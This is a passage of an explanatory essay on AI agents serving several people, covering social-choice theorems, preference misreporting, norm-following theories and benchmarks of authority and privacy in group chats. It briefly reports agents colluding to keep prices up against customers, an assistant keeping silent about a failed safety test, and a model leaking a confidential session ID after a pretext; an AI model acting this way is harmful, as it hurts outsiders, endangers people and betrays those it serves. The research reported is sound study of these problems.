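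Groups can still make reasonable decisions despite the theorem. In the table, Ruth and Tomasz both put X first, so majority voting works without difficulty. Arrow's result applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of preferences, which is sometimes an unreasonable requirement. For example, if the trips differ only in price, and each friend has an ideal price and likes a trip less the further its price is from that ideal, then majority cycles can't occur.

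The sum and maximin avoid Arrow's conclusion because they use comparisons between people, which rankings don't contain. Sen proved that the impossibility remains even if each person's utility is measured on a numerical scale, as long as nothing connects one person's scale with another's. An agent that has to handle any combination of preferences must therefore either compare people's utilities or give up one of Arrow's other conditions.

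### Hanne's false report

All of this assumed honest ratings. Suppose Hanne reports 0, 4 and 10 for X, Y and Z instead of the honest ratings of 1, 4 and 5. The sums become 18, 17 and 20, so an agent that chooses the option with the highest sum books Z. Hanne gets 5 instead of 1, Ruth and Tomasz each drop from 9 to 5, and the true total falls from 19 to 15.

The other rules have the same weakness. Under the product rule, Hanne's false report moves the choice from Y to Z and gives her one more point. Under maximin, Ruth can report 0 for Z, which moves the choice from Z to Y and raises her utility from 5 to 8.

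Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this is a general problem. Suppose a rule accepts every combination of rankings, always names exactly one winner, and has at least three possible winners. Then either one person always gets their way, or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting. Gibbard's version also covers procedures in which people report numbers or take other actions. Adding chance doesn't help much, because he showed in 1978 that a lottery-based procedure is safe from manipulation only if it is a random mixture of procedures in which one person chooses and procedures that choose between two fixed options. For example, the friends could draw a name and let that person choose. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but Y, which is nobody's favourite, would never win.

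The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not how often people exploit them. No one gains by lying in a majority vote between two options, or when the options fall along a line, as with the prices, and the group chooses the middle person's favourite. People may also lack the information or patience to work out a lie that would benefit them, though this protection could weaken once everyone has an agent that can do the calculation for them.

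### Making a false report expensive

An *assistance game* models an agent that acts for a person, called the principal, and has to learn that person's utilities from what they do. With one principal, both sides want the agent to learn those utilities correctly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several principals, each of whom may gain by misleading the agent. In the paper's main version, the principals first act for themselves while the agent watches, and the agent then acts to maximise the sum of their utilities.

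People can manipulate a standard method for learning goals from behaviour, which pools everybody's demonstrations and looks for one set of goals that explains them. In one paper's small simulated grid, a person did best by acting honestly when the other person had similar goals, and by acting differently when their goals were opposed. In a second paper of the same name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly find the misleading demonstration that benefits a person most. This is usually an exaggeration, because overstating a preference pulls the compromise towards that person's side. They compare this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was making racist remarks within 24 hours because pranksters fed it extreme messages.

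Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. A person's total payoff is then

β × (value to them of their own action) + (value to them of what the agent does later)

where β measures how much the action matters compared with the agent's later decision. For a single choice with whole-number utilities from 0 to M, pretending to have a different favourite costs at least β and can gain at most M. If β is larger than M, honesty is always the best strategy, whatever the others do.

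Smaller values of β help too. Suppose three people vote for one of three options, with ties broken at random, and one voter values the options at 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. If one of the others votes for her second choice and the other for her third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while voting for her second choice secures 0.40, so she lies. But if she also receives the option she votes for, and this matters as much as the result (β = 1), an honest vote is worth 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88 and a lie 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, so she votes honestly. Across all possible utilities that add up to 1, the share of voters who could gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth.

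Even when people act honestly, their actions can still tell the agent too little about what they want. If each friend took a weekend alone, Ruth and Tomasz would choose X and Hanne would choose Z. The agent would learn their favourites but not how much they care, and a compromise worth 9 to everybody may be nobody's favourite. In the first paper, Fickinger and colleagues prove that an agent with several principals can therefore keep choosing badly for as long as it runs, even if everyone behaves honestly and without error. They propose not carrying out a choice that the same person has already made, so that people have to work down their lists and reveal a full ranking. In the worst case, the best possible total is then larger than the agent's by a factor that grows at most in proportion to √(M log M), where M is now the number of options.

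Alternatively, a scheme known as VCG makes each person pay for the loss their report causes the others. Without Hanne, the best trip for Ruth and Tomasz is X, worth 18 to them together. Her false report leaves them with 10, so she would owe 8 for a gain of 4 and be worse off for lying. But VCG requires converting utility into money, and the same price matters more to Imran than to a wealthier friend.

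Neither remedy fits a group chat very well. Typing "I'd hate the mountains" takes almost no effort, which puts β close to zero, and friends are unlikely to pay each other for their opinions. Learning from what people chose before they knew an agent was watching may be more practical, though it raises privacy problems. The paper describes its settings as fairly simple and the general problem as open.

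### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's argument also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what happens when they don't, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

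If the robot always splits the cake, each person gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake, which has a utility of 30, to whoever was right about the colour, each *expects* 0.9 × 30 = 27, because each is 90% sure of being right. Both therefore prefer this arrangement in advance. No robot that keeps fixed weights on their utilities and recalculates expected utility after seeing the cake can offer both of them an expected 27.

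Critch was looking for *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning policies that can't be made better for one person without being made worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. These policies must use each person's own beliefs to estimate what is good for that person, and must give person i at each moment the weight

wᵢ × (probability that person i's beliefs gave to what the agent has observed)

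If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, both weights would change by the same factor, so their relative weights would stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

The shift can be drastic. If Ruth gives each day an 80% chance of staying dry, Tomasz gives it 50%, and ten dry days follow, Ruth's weight relative to his grows by a factor of (0.8/0.5)¹⁰, or about 110. Tomasz would lose almost all his influence because he was too pessimistic about the weather, even if the trips still matter to him just as much. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such an arrangement works only if people are still willing to honour it after the implicit bets are settled.

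One reason to doubt that the agent should offer the bet is that Alice and Bob agree to it only because at least one of them is wrong. The bet is worth 30 in total and the split is worth 40, whatever probability an outsider gives to red. Philosophers call this spurious unanimity, and their standard example is two men who agree to a duel because each overestimates his chances. The result assumes that people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In a group of friends, the agent should usually get them to compare their evidence first, which Critch and Russell also suggest as a direction for future work.

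### What a score can leave out

Every rule so far takes the members' utilities as given and returns a score. One objection is that a good group outcome also depends on whether the members trust each other and can revisit the decision later. If the assistant books Z without asking anyone, the friends get the same trip as they would after a fair discussion, but Hanne may feel ignored and Ruth may not accept the next decision. A refundable booking may also be better than a slightly nicer one that nobody can change.

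A defender of welfare functions can answer most of these objections by including more of what people care about in their utilities. Hanne's utility can include being heard, and a refundable booking has higher expected utility if plans may change. This works in principle, but it makes the utilities much harder to measure. An agent rewarded only for ratings of the trip will not learn to protect trust or keep options open.

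The same answer is harder to give about rights. Sen imagined two people, Lewd and Prude, and a scandalous novel. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it left unread. Prude would most like nobody to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants Lewd to read it. If each may decide whether he himself reads it, the group must rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the group's ranking forms a cycle. Even if Sen misdescribed what a right is, as some authors argue, a score that rises whenever everyone's utility does will rank Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, regardless of who ought to decide. An agent could instead follow the group's norms about who decides what.

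Preferences that change during the discussion are an even more serious problem. Suppose Hanne learns that the mountain town has a cable car, and her rating for X rises from 1 to 6. X then wins under all three rules, and the discussion has plainly helped. Now suppose instead that there is no cable car, and Ruth has worn Hanne down until she rates X at 6. The final ratings are identical, so any function of those ratings gives both cases the same score. The score could also depend on how the preferences came about, but then it would no longer be a function of the members' utilities alone.

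Discussion can make group decisions easier, so ignoring changes of opinion and using everybody's first opinions would not be a solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments with deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss a question, are consistent with the idea that discussion leads people to see the options along a common line. When people see the options this way, majority cycles can't occur.

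### An agent each, and a negotiation

In the rival approach, each friend has an agent loyal only to them, and the agents negotiate the outcome instead of using a common score.

Giving each person their own agent has several advantages. Nobody has to decide in advance how much weight each person's interests get, and ordinary single-user training already aims at serving one person. Imran's agent can keep his budget private by rejecting expensive cabins without explaining why. If each agent can refuse deals and judges them correctly, nobody ends up with a deal that is worse for them than no deal. A person can also replace an agent that serves them badly, which is harder when four people share one.

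But bargaining power can still give some people's interests more weight than others'. Suppose Ruth and Tomasz could each have a weekend worth 4 if the negotiation failed, while Hanne would have nothing. The products of their gains over no agreement are then 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 for X, 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 for Y and 1 × 1 × 5 = 5 for Z. The Nash product is now highest for X, Hanne's worst trip, because she needs an agreement more than the others do. Ruth may also get a better deal if she pays for a more capable model than Hanne can afford, or one that developers have trained to negotiate. A shared agent can at least have a policy of giving everyone equal weight.

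Having delegates negotiate doesn't remove the reasons to mislead either. A negotiation is a procedure that turns people's actions into a result, so Gibbard's theorem applies to it. Negotiations can also fail when an agreement would have helped everyone. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either could turn out to value the item more, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile trade. Each side has a reason to hold out for a better price, which can prevent a trade that would have benefited both.

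Critch and Russell suggest that office software controlled by a whole team, and robots controlled by a whole family, would improve on a separate system for each person. They argue for sharing partly because of a larger concern, that countries that can't agree on a policy for a joint AI system could race to build their own, with less time to make them safe. Sharing also requires agreement, though, because the principals have to settle the starting weights before the agent can use them.

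Loyal agents don't protect people outside the negotiation. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, each seller had an interest in higher prices, and when the sellers kept prices up, the loss fell on customers who had no agent in the conversation. A shared agent also ignores outsiders if its weighted sum includes only its principals' interests. In both cases, someone has to decide whose interests count before the agents bargain or the shared agent computes its sum.

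## Following a group's norms instead of maximising its welfare

An agent that combines people's interests into a score needs utilities, weights and a way to compare one person with another. A new friend who joins the planning chat has none of these and mostly goes by her sense of what people say there and what they keep to themselves. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that AI agents should do something similar.

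Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use *appropriateness* to mean the sense of what one may do, say or wear around particular people. They start by asking how people can live together despite disagreeing. They think societies manage this because they have ways of containing conflict, not because everybody shares some deep goal that an AI system would only have to find and pursue. *Societal and technological progress*, a later paper by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a legislature, whose members disagree on most issues but still pass laws because they follow the same rules of debate.

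This is a better argument against a hidden common goal than against welfare functions. Harsanyi's sum doesn't require people to want the same thing. It does require weights, but norms can often settle a conflict without them. If the friends take turns choosing the weekend and it's Hanne's turn, nobody has to work out how much weight to give a point on her scale.

### What a person like me does here

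An agent that maximises a score goes through its options, predicts what would follow from each, and picks the one with the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues think that people seldom decide this way. They borrow three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen:

1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. How does someone like me usually act here?

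People rarely ask themselves these questions explicitly. The proposal is that the brain answers them by *predictive pattern completion*, which means continuing a sequence in a likely way, as a language model continues a text. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden has a similar effect, but it will also come up in many other situations with apples. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) adds a plate to the example. Alice needs no rule against eating the plate, because the network that completes the pattern already contains the knowledge that people don't eat plates.

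The forbidden apple illustrates an *explicit* norm, one that people can put into words. An agent can start following such a norm as soon as somebody writes it into its instructions. *Implicit* norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are hard to put into words. According to the theory, they are stored in the network's weights, like the knowledge about plates, and change slowly with repeated experience.

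This is a speculative account of the human brain, but it is close to a literal description of an agent built on a language model. It could therefore be useful for designing agents even if it is wrong about people.

### How disapproval makes a norm

A *sanction*, in this theory, is anything people say or do to convey approval or disapproval, from a smile to exclusion from the group. Behaviour counts as a norm when sanctioning it is itself an established custom. If only Hanne frowns at swearing, that's her preference, but there's a norm against it if people generally frown at it because others always have. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar standard to simulated societies of language models, where matching behaviour alone doesn't show that a norm exists. In the naming game, for example, agents lost points for a mismatch but never disapproved of each other's choices, so they formed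 a convention rather than a norm.

In the 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues treat a sanction as information, not as a reward. Write p(a | c) for the probability that someone does a in context c. That person is sensitive to a sanction s if

p(a | c, plus a memory that somebody did a and received s) < p(a | c)

The "somebody" can be anyone. When a woman tells her friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister presumably doesn't hear it, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the agent that receives a penalty learns from it, so an agent that could learn only this way would have to break every rule to find out about it.

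Leibo and colleagues conjecture that groups tend to keep the norms they have, and that newcomers adopt these norms by observing sanctions.

### From norms to a training target

The case for training agents along these lines has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge conduct by its context, so the same act can be right in one group and wrong in another.
2. Groups have different norms, and their members can live by them without agreeing on values.
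3. An agent can learn a group's norms from its members' approval and disapproval.
4. Therefore, developers should train an agent to fit the group it is in.

Everyday examples support the claims about context and differences between groups. Leibo and colleagues imagine one language model behind two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy writing. The model is equally capable in both, but a rude joke that would be a fault in the support app may be just what a user of the comedy app wants. A single standard for both would have to suit the support app, which helps explain why so many chatbots sound like customer service. The 2025 paper therefore recommends giving agents more information about their surroundings, letting communities shape the norms of the systems they use, updating those systems continually from feedback, and dividing authority over them among users, developers, companies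 and governments.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that fitting in is worth aiming at. According to the theory, it is worth aiming at because shared norms often prevent conflict and help people cooperate. But this makes following norms a means to something like the group's welfare, so a defender of welfare functions could accept norm-following as a rule of thumb. The disagreement then matters only when following a norm leads to a worse result for the group.

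### One joke in two channels

Suppose Ruth, Imran, Hanne and Tomasz also work together, and the same assistant is in their private chat and in a work channel that only the four of them use. Tomasz once drove forty kilometres in the wrong direction, and his friends still tease him about it. When the assistant is planning their weekend in the private chat, it suggests that anyone but Tomasz should navigate, and everyone laughs. On Monday it makes the same joke in the work channel while planning a visit to a client, and nobody laughs.

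The people and the words are the same, but at work Tomasz's competence matters. A welfare function can account for this by lowering his utility when colleagues joke about his competence. But to estimate how much to lower it, the agent has to know how people take such a joke at work, and once it knows that, it hardly needs the welfare score.

The case is harder because the right behaviour also depends on what kind of person the agent is. Leibo and colleagues mention that someone may make a critical joke about their own father, while a listener who agrees too heartily oversteps. Similarly, an assistant that has read two years of teasing may join in as if it were a fifth friend, although the four may allow such jokes only among themselves. Leibo and colleagues reserve the word "norm" for standards that hold among strangers, and they think that what suits friends depends on their history together.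 General knowledge of jokes and offices isn't enough to tell the agent whether it may join in, so it would have to learn this from these four people's reactions.

### Practising on harmless berries

Some earlier research on this kind of learning used agents without language. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) trained agents by reinforcement learning in a foraging game. Some berries in the game were poisonous, but the harm was delayed, which made it hard for agents to connect it with the berry. Agents did better when eating these berries was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it. A larger team published the work in *PNAS* in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

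The researchers then added a taboo against a harmless berry. This "silly rule" protects nobody and keeps agents from eating some good food. Yet it helped them learn to punish violations and respect taboos faster and more stably, and it led to better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. This is probably because a second taboo gives agents more practice at noticing and punishing violations. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had earlier given a formal argument that groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs, provided that the rules themselves don't reduce payoffs.

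These results suggest that an agent shouldn't dismiss a custom, such as starting every message with a project code, just because it looks pointless. But the researchers chose the taboos themselves, and the agents learned to obey and enforce them within one game. The experiment gives little evidence about whether a newcomer could work out an unfamiliar group's rules.

### Finding out a rule nobody states

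Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with current language models in *NormGym*. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with six to ten characters in all. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also has a hidden rule, one of fifty that the researchers invented, such as that a certain door is off limits or that a queue must zigzag. The simulation doesn't prevent characters from breaking the rule, but it marks offenders with a red X that everyone can see.

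The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and refine its guess about the rule. In the test that follows, it can no longer revise its guess, and the shortest route to its goal always breaks the rule. It succeeds only if it finishes the errand without any violations.

| Who controlled the newcomer | Success in a familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
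| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| People, best performance for each rule | 88.0% |

Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol did well when it knew the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. The human score is inflated because it covers only half of the rules and uses the best of about four attempts at each.

The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others behave correctly. Part of this difference may be reasonable, since an agent penalised while trying to comply learns that its guess is wrong, whereas somebody else's penalty may only confirm the guess. But in one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that moving within a distance of six of a member of another group was forbidden. It saw others do this 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the belief only after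 being penalised itself. This is evidence against the conjecture that newcomers will pick up norms by observation, at least for these models.

Training helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. The best version learned both to choose permitted moves and to judge other characters' moves. Its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 tests, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

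In another experiment, a newcomer mistook individual members' quirks for the group's norm. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on difficult exam questions, which it could discuss with two other agents. These agents replied only "No response." unless the newcomer followed their hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer that only remembered earlier discussions rarely followed the norm. It did better with a separate component that edited its messages to match the group. But when individual members had quirks, the component copied those too. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the component concluded that every message also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

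Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no drawback, so Wynn and colleagues added one. They limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that took up much of that space, such as writing a sonnet before the answer. Children copy unnecessary actions less when copying has a drawback, but the models kept copying. With the strongest model in the editing role, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. The word limit alone may explain some of the fall, because the researchers introduced it together with these quirks. Not every model has this tendency. When Li and colleagues gave every other character a pointless habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the rule, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight rules it had mastered before.

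Following norms may be even harder for a newcomer to a real group. Both experiments used stable norms and sanctioned violations immediately, whereas real norms change and people often hide their disapproval. A newcomer can ask about the norms, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 90.7% suggests that a clear answer would help a great deal. But asking only helps with norms that members can put into words.

### When the junior knows better

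Leibo and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. Two colleagues, Martha and Rick, chat on the way to their classes. Martha is senior to Rick, who is coming up for promotion, and it wouldn't occur to them to discuss certain things that are on both their minds. In this case, following the norm lets them avoid an awkward subject on a pleasant walk and does no harm.

Suppose juniors on a team don't contradict seniors. The senior engineer thinks a pump's seal has passed every test and wants to ship the pump on Thursday. Amina, a junior who ran the tests, knows that the seal failed the last one, but she says nothing. The team's AI assistant has her report. If it does what someone in its position would normally do on such a team, it will probably keep quiet too. An agent that maximised the team's welfare would try to bring up the failed test. This kind of silence can do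 harm, as it did when Huang and colleagues' simulated medical team deferred to a senior clinician's wrong plan.

A defender of the theory can reply that the norm forbids contradicting a senior but not informing one. The assistant could ask for the latest test results before anyone confirms the date, or send the senior engineer a private note. An agent with a good sense of the norm may even do this better than one that announces the mistake in front of everybody. The norms of the team's company and profession may also require engineers to report a failed test.

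These replies don't cover every case. The senior engineer may take even a private note as an insult, and the company may have no rule about failed tests. Then the team's norm and its welfare do conflict, and silence is hard to defend if the pump could injure someone.

Learning from the team's reactions would make this worse. The team disapproves of a contradiction immediately, but the seal may not fail for months, so an agent would learn to keep quiet long before it saw the harm from doing so. The taboo in the berry game helped because agents punished something whose harm came later, whereas Amina's team punishes speaking up, which would prevent the harm. A developer could add a duty to disclose known dangers that no team's norm can override, but that duty would have to come from outside the team.

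### Unjust norms and many copies of one agent

Leibo and colleagues (2024) concede that "appropriate" doesn't mean "morally good". Slave-owning societies considered conduct appropriate that people now find abhorrent. They also cite research showing that women are asked to do necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men are, and more often agree or volunteer to do them. An assistant that assigned minute-taking by following a team's usual pattern might give it to Hanne every week.

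A group's norms can also affect people outside it, as in the 2025 paper's example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Leibo and colleagues treat such conflicts as normal in a diverse society and leave them to courts, legislatures and negotiation. They propose that communities customise their AI systems within broader limits set by society, while the provider of the underlying model maintains basic safeguards. They call this pragmatism and reject the charge of relativism.

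The proposal works best where the wider society has a better norm than the group. A group of sellers may disapprove of price cuts, but an agent can follow the law instead if it forbids price fixing. If the wider society shares the injustice, as with slavery, the agent has no better norm to appeal to. Somebody also has to choose the safeguards, which reopens the dispute over values that the theory was meant to avoid. A welfare function that gave enslaved people full weight would count their suffering regardless of what anyone considered appropriate, but somebody would first have to decide to include them.

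Agents that work in many groups at once raise a different problem. According to the theory, norms are stable because one person who behaves differently adds only one example against a great many precedents. But if copies of the same model work in a hundred thousand team channels, their habits become precedents in all of them. They could preserve old norms by repeating what was usual in their training data, or push many groups in the same direction without anyone having chosen it. In the experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could change a convention. One assistant in a channel with three people makes up a quarter of the members, though the threshold may not carry over to a workplace.

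The 2025 paper considers the related worry that powerful systems might manipulate the feedback they learn from. It calls for decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but it doesn't explain how to build them. Letting each community customise its agent would make the agents' influence less uniform, but only in communities that change the default settings.

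## Who is speaking, who decides and who may know

Many of a group's norms apply only to particular people. In a work channel, one member might be allowed to approve payments and another to see the payroll. To respect these norms, an agent has to track three things for each member: which messages they wrote and whom they were talking to (identity and addressee), which decisions they can make (authority), and which information they may receive (permission). None of these follows from the others. For example, Ruth might have the authority to set Hanne a deadline but not have permission to read Hanne's medical file.

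### Five messages in one user turn

Suppose Ruth leads the team of four, and their assistant is preparing an offer for a client. It receives five messages in this order:

1. Ruth tells everyone that the offer must not go out until she has approved it.
2. Hanne asks Tomasz, without typing his name, "Can you check my figures?"
3. Imran tells the assistant privately that he now earns 61,000 euros, so that it can update the labour costs.
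4. Tomasz tells the assistant to send the client the offer today.
5. Hanne asks the assistant in the channel why the labour costs have gone up.

The model typically gets all this as a single user turn, with the senders' names as ordinary text. If it treats this like any other user turn, it makes three mistakes. It takes the "you" in Hanne's question to mean itself and checks the figures, so Tomasz assumes he doesn't have to. It sends the offer, because a single user who gives a new instruction has normally changed their mind about the old one. And it tells the whole channel that Imran now earns 61,000 euros, because a user's own information is normally safe to use in a reply to that user.

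A good model may avoid all three mistakes, since it can read the names. Researchers have tested how often models avoid these mistakes, mostly with simulated people.

### Who is talking to whom

A chat program records who sent each message, but the addressee is harder to identify, especially in speech. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of meetings in which four people played a design team. Human judges and models had to say whether each utterance was meant for one participant, for the group or for nobody in particular. On a sample of 347 utterances, the judges were right 66.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.4%. The judges were not native speakers of English and had not taken part in the meetings, so the participants would probably have done better.

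Gemini relied mostly on the words. Its accuracy fell to 38.3% without the preceding conversation, but only to 59.6% without sound and video. Training on labelled examples helps small models somewhat. In *BEARING* (2026), training on 4,000 labelled utterances raised a small model's accuracy by 7.4 points, to the level of a larger model without that training. Both were right only a little more than half the time, and always answering "group" would have been right 47.2% of the time.

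*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) tested three models on 40 generated conversations between two people and an agent in a virtual room. When the wording made it clear who was being addressed, two of the models were almost always right about whether to answer. The third answered 61.9% of the remarks clearly meant for the other person.

Other remarks gave no clue to the addressee. A Qwen model identified the addressee of these remarks 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the prompt also said where the speaker was looking, the model's accuracy rose to 99.5% if the speaker looked at the addressee and fell to 9.2% if the speaker looked at the other party. A sensible listener would have followed the speaker's gaze and made the same mistake, since human judges who saw only the text were also close to chance.

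Even when it's obvious who is asking, the agent has to take it into account when answering. The answer to "When is my deadline?" depends on whether Ruth or Hanne is asking, and "token" may mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on such questions about long simulated workplace conversations. The best system answered 46.0% correctly, hardly more than the 43.2% that a simple keyword search achieved. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a basic search system had failed to answer.

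They attribute part of the problem to memory systems that resolve contradictions by overwriting the older statement. If Ruth says that the launch is in May and Tomasz later says June, such a system keeps only June. That would be right if a single user were correcting themselves, but Ruth and Tomasz may disagree, and Ruth may be the only one who can settle it.

### Three tasks with simulated colleagues

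Muses-Bench, the benchmark in which Yang and colleagues found that several principals make scheduling harder, also tests authority and permission. Its users are simulated office workers, each with a job title and an authority level from 1 to 10. The researchers ran 26 models on three tasks.

In the instruction task, users make requests that may conflict. A chief executive wants work on a new AI model to stop, for example, while an engineer wants to continue and to post about it on a personal blog. The assistant lists the instructions it would follow. The correct list depends on a stated goal for the company and on the rule that higher authority wins. The score is

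F1 = 2 × (valid instructions accepted) / (all instructions accepted + all valid instructions)

If four instructions are valid and the assistant accepts five, including three of the valid ones, it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) = 0.67. Accepting invalid instructions and rejecting valid ones both lower the score. A separate score measures how well models carry out instructions with checkable requirements, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

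In the access task, the assistant guards confidential material, such as salary data, and has a list of the people who may see it. The list does not depend on rank. Some users who aren't on it claim to have permission, press for an answer or try role-play. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who get nothing confidential, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

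In the meeting task, the assistant has to find a time over several turns. In half of the 216 scenarios, everyone states their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask for some of it. The assistant succeeds if the final time suits everyone who must attend.

| Score, out of 100 | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing instructions (F1) | 97.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 79.4 | 14.8 (Llama 3 8B) |
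| Carrying them out | 93.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 80.1 | 29.8 (Llama 3 8B) |
| Privacy | 100.0 (GPT-5.2) | 92.3 | 77.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Utility | 97.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 76.5 | 54.9 (GPT-5 Nano) |
| Meetings scheduled | 80.1 (GLM-5.3) | 50.8 | 22.9 (Llama 3 70B) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 served authorised users best and protected the material worst. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing, but almost four in ten authorised users didn't get what they had asked for. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 on privacy and 92.9 on utility, so models don't have to give up that much of one for the other.

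Newer models are generally better, but progress is uneven. On choosing which instructions to follow, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 57.1, GPT-5.4 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.9. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer than half the instructions it should have followed.

Models also carry out instructions less well when users' instructions conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 when the instructions were compatible and 86.8 when they conflicted, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62.

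### More rounds, more people

Models tend to protect private information less well as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In one transcript, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised user, who then came back with a pretext. The model gave away a confidential session ID while still insisting that direct access to the vault was forbidden, applying the rule to the vault but not to the information inside.

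Scheduling becomes harder as the group grows. Between 2 and 20 participants, the success rate fell substantially and the assistant needed more turns.

How the prompt attached names to messages made little difference. Yang and colleagues tried "says" after the name, a colon after the name, and tags around each message. In the access task, the choice of model mattered far more than the format. Clearer labels are therefore unlikely to solve the problem, but a separate role for each person, which the researchers couldn't test, might help.

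Rerunning the access task with each user alone tested whether the presence of other people makes models leak. Over the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20.2 points when other users were present and by only 6.6 when it faced the same attacker alone. GPT-5.2 instead leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with the attacker and in none when others were present, perhaps because the authorised users' requests reminded it of the access rule. It also served authorised users much better when each was alone with it, scoring 99.5 instead of 60.3. A single-user test would therefore have overstated how much GPT-5.2 leaks in a group and understated how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 does.

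The absolute figures are weak evidence about real offices, because another language model played the users. When Yang and colleagues replaced that model with a weaker one, the share of successful meetings fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Reviewers found 60 sampled cases plausible, rating them 4.2 out of 5 on average, but no real team took part.

Muses-Bench also fixes in advance whose instructions take priority and who may see what, so it measures whether a model can apply such rules, not whether it could learn whose wishes should count.

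### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose Ruth, who outranks Tomasz, slightly prefers Thursday for a client visit, but Tomasz is having an operation that day. An assistant that ranks people by authority books Thursday. If it weighted their utilities instead, a strong enough need of Tomasz's could outweigh Ruth's slight preference, but under a strict ranking it never can. One could object that the ranking hasn't resolved the conflict, since the assistant decided by ignoring Tomasz's needs.

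Defenders of rankings can reply that organisations need somebody who can end a disagreement and answer for the result. A team can't reopen a decision every time a new message arrives. Tomasz's instruction to send the offer shouldn't override Ruth's just because it came later or sounded more urgent, but without a rule about authority, an assistant may decide on those grounds.

This is a good argument for having someone decide, but it doesn't require the same person to decide everything. Ruth could be responsible for the delivery date and a junior engineer for the safety test. Yang and colleagues say their hierarchy is part of the benchmark's setup, not a recommendation. They think real authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and that people should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They warn that ranking people by seniority alone could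 reinforce existing imbalances of power.

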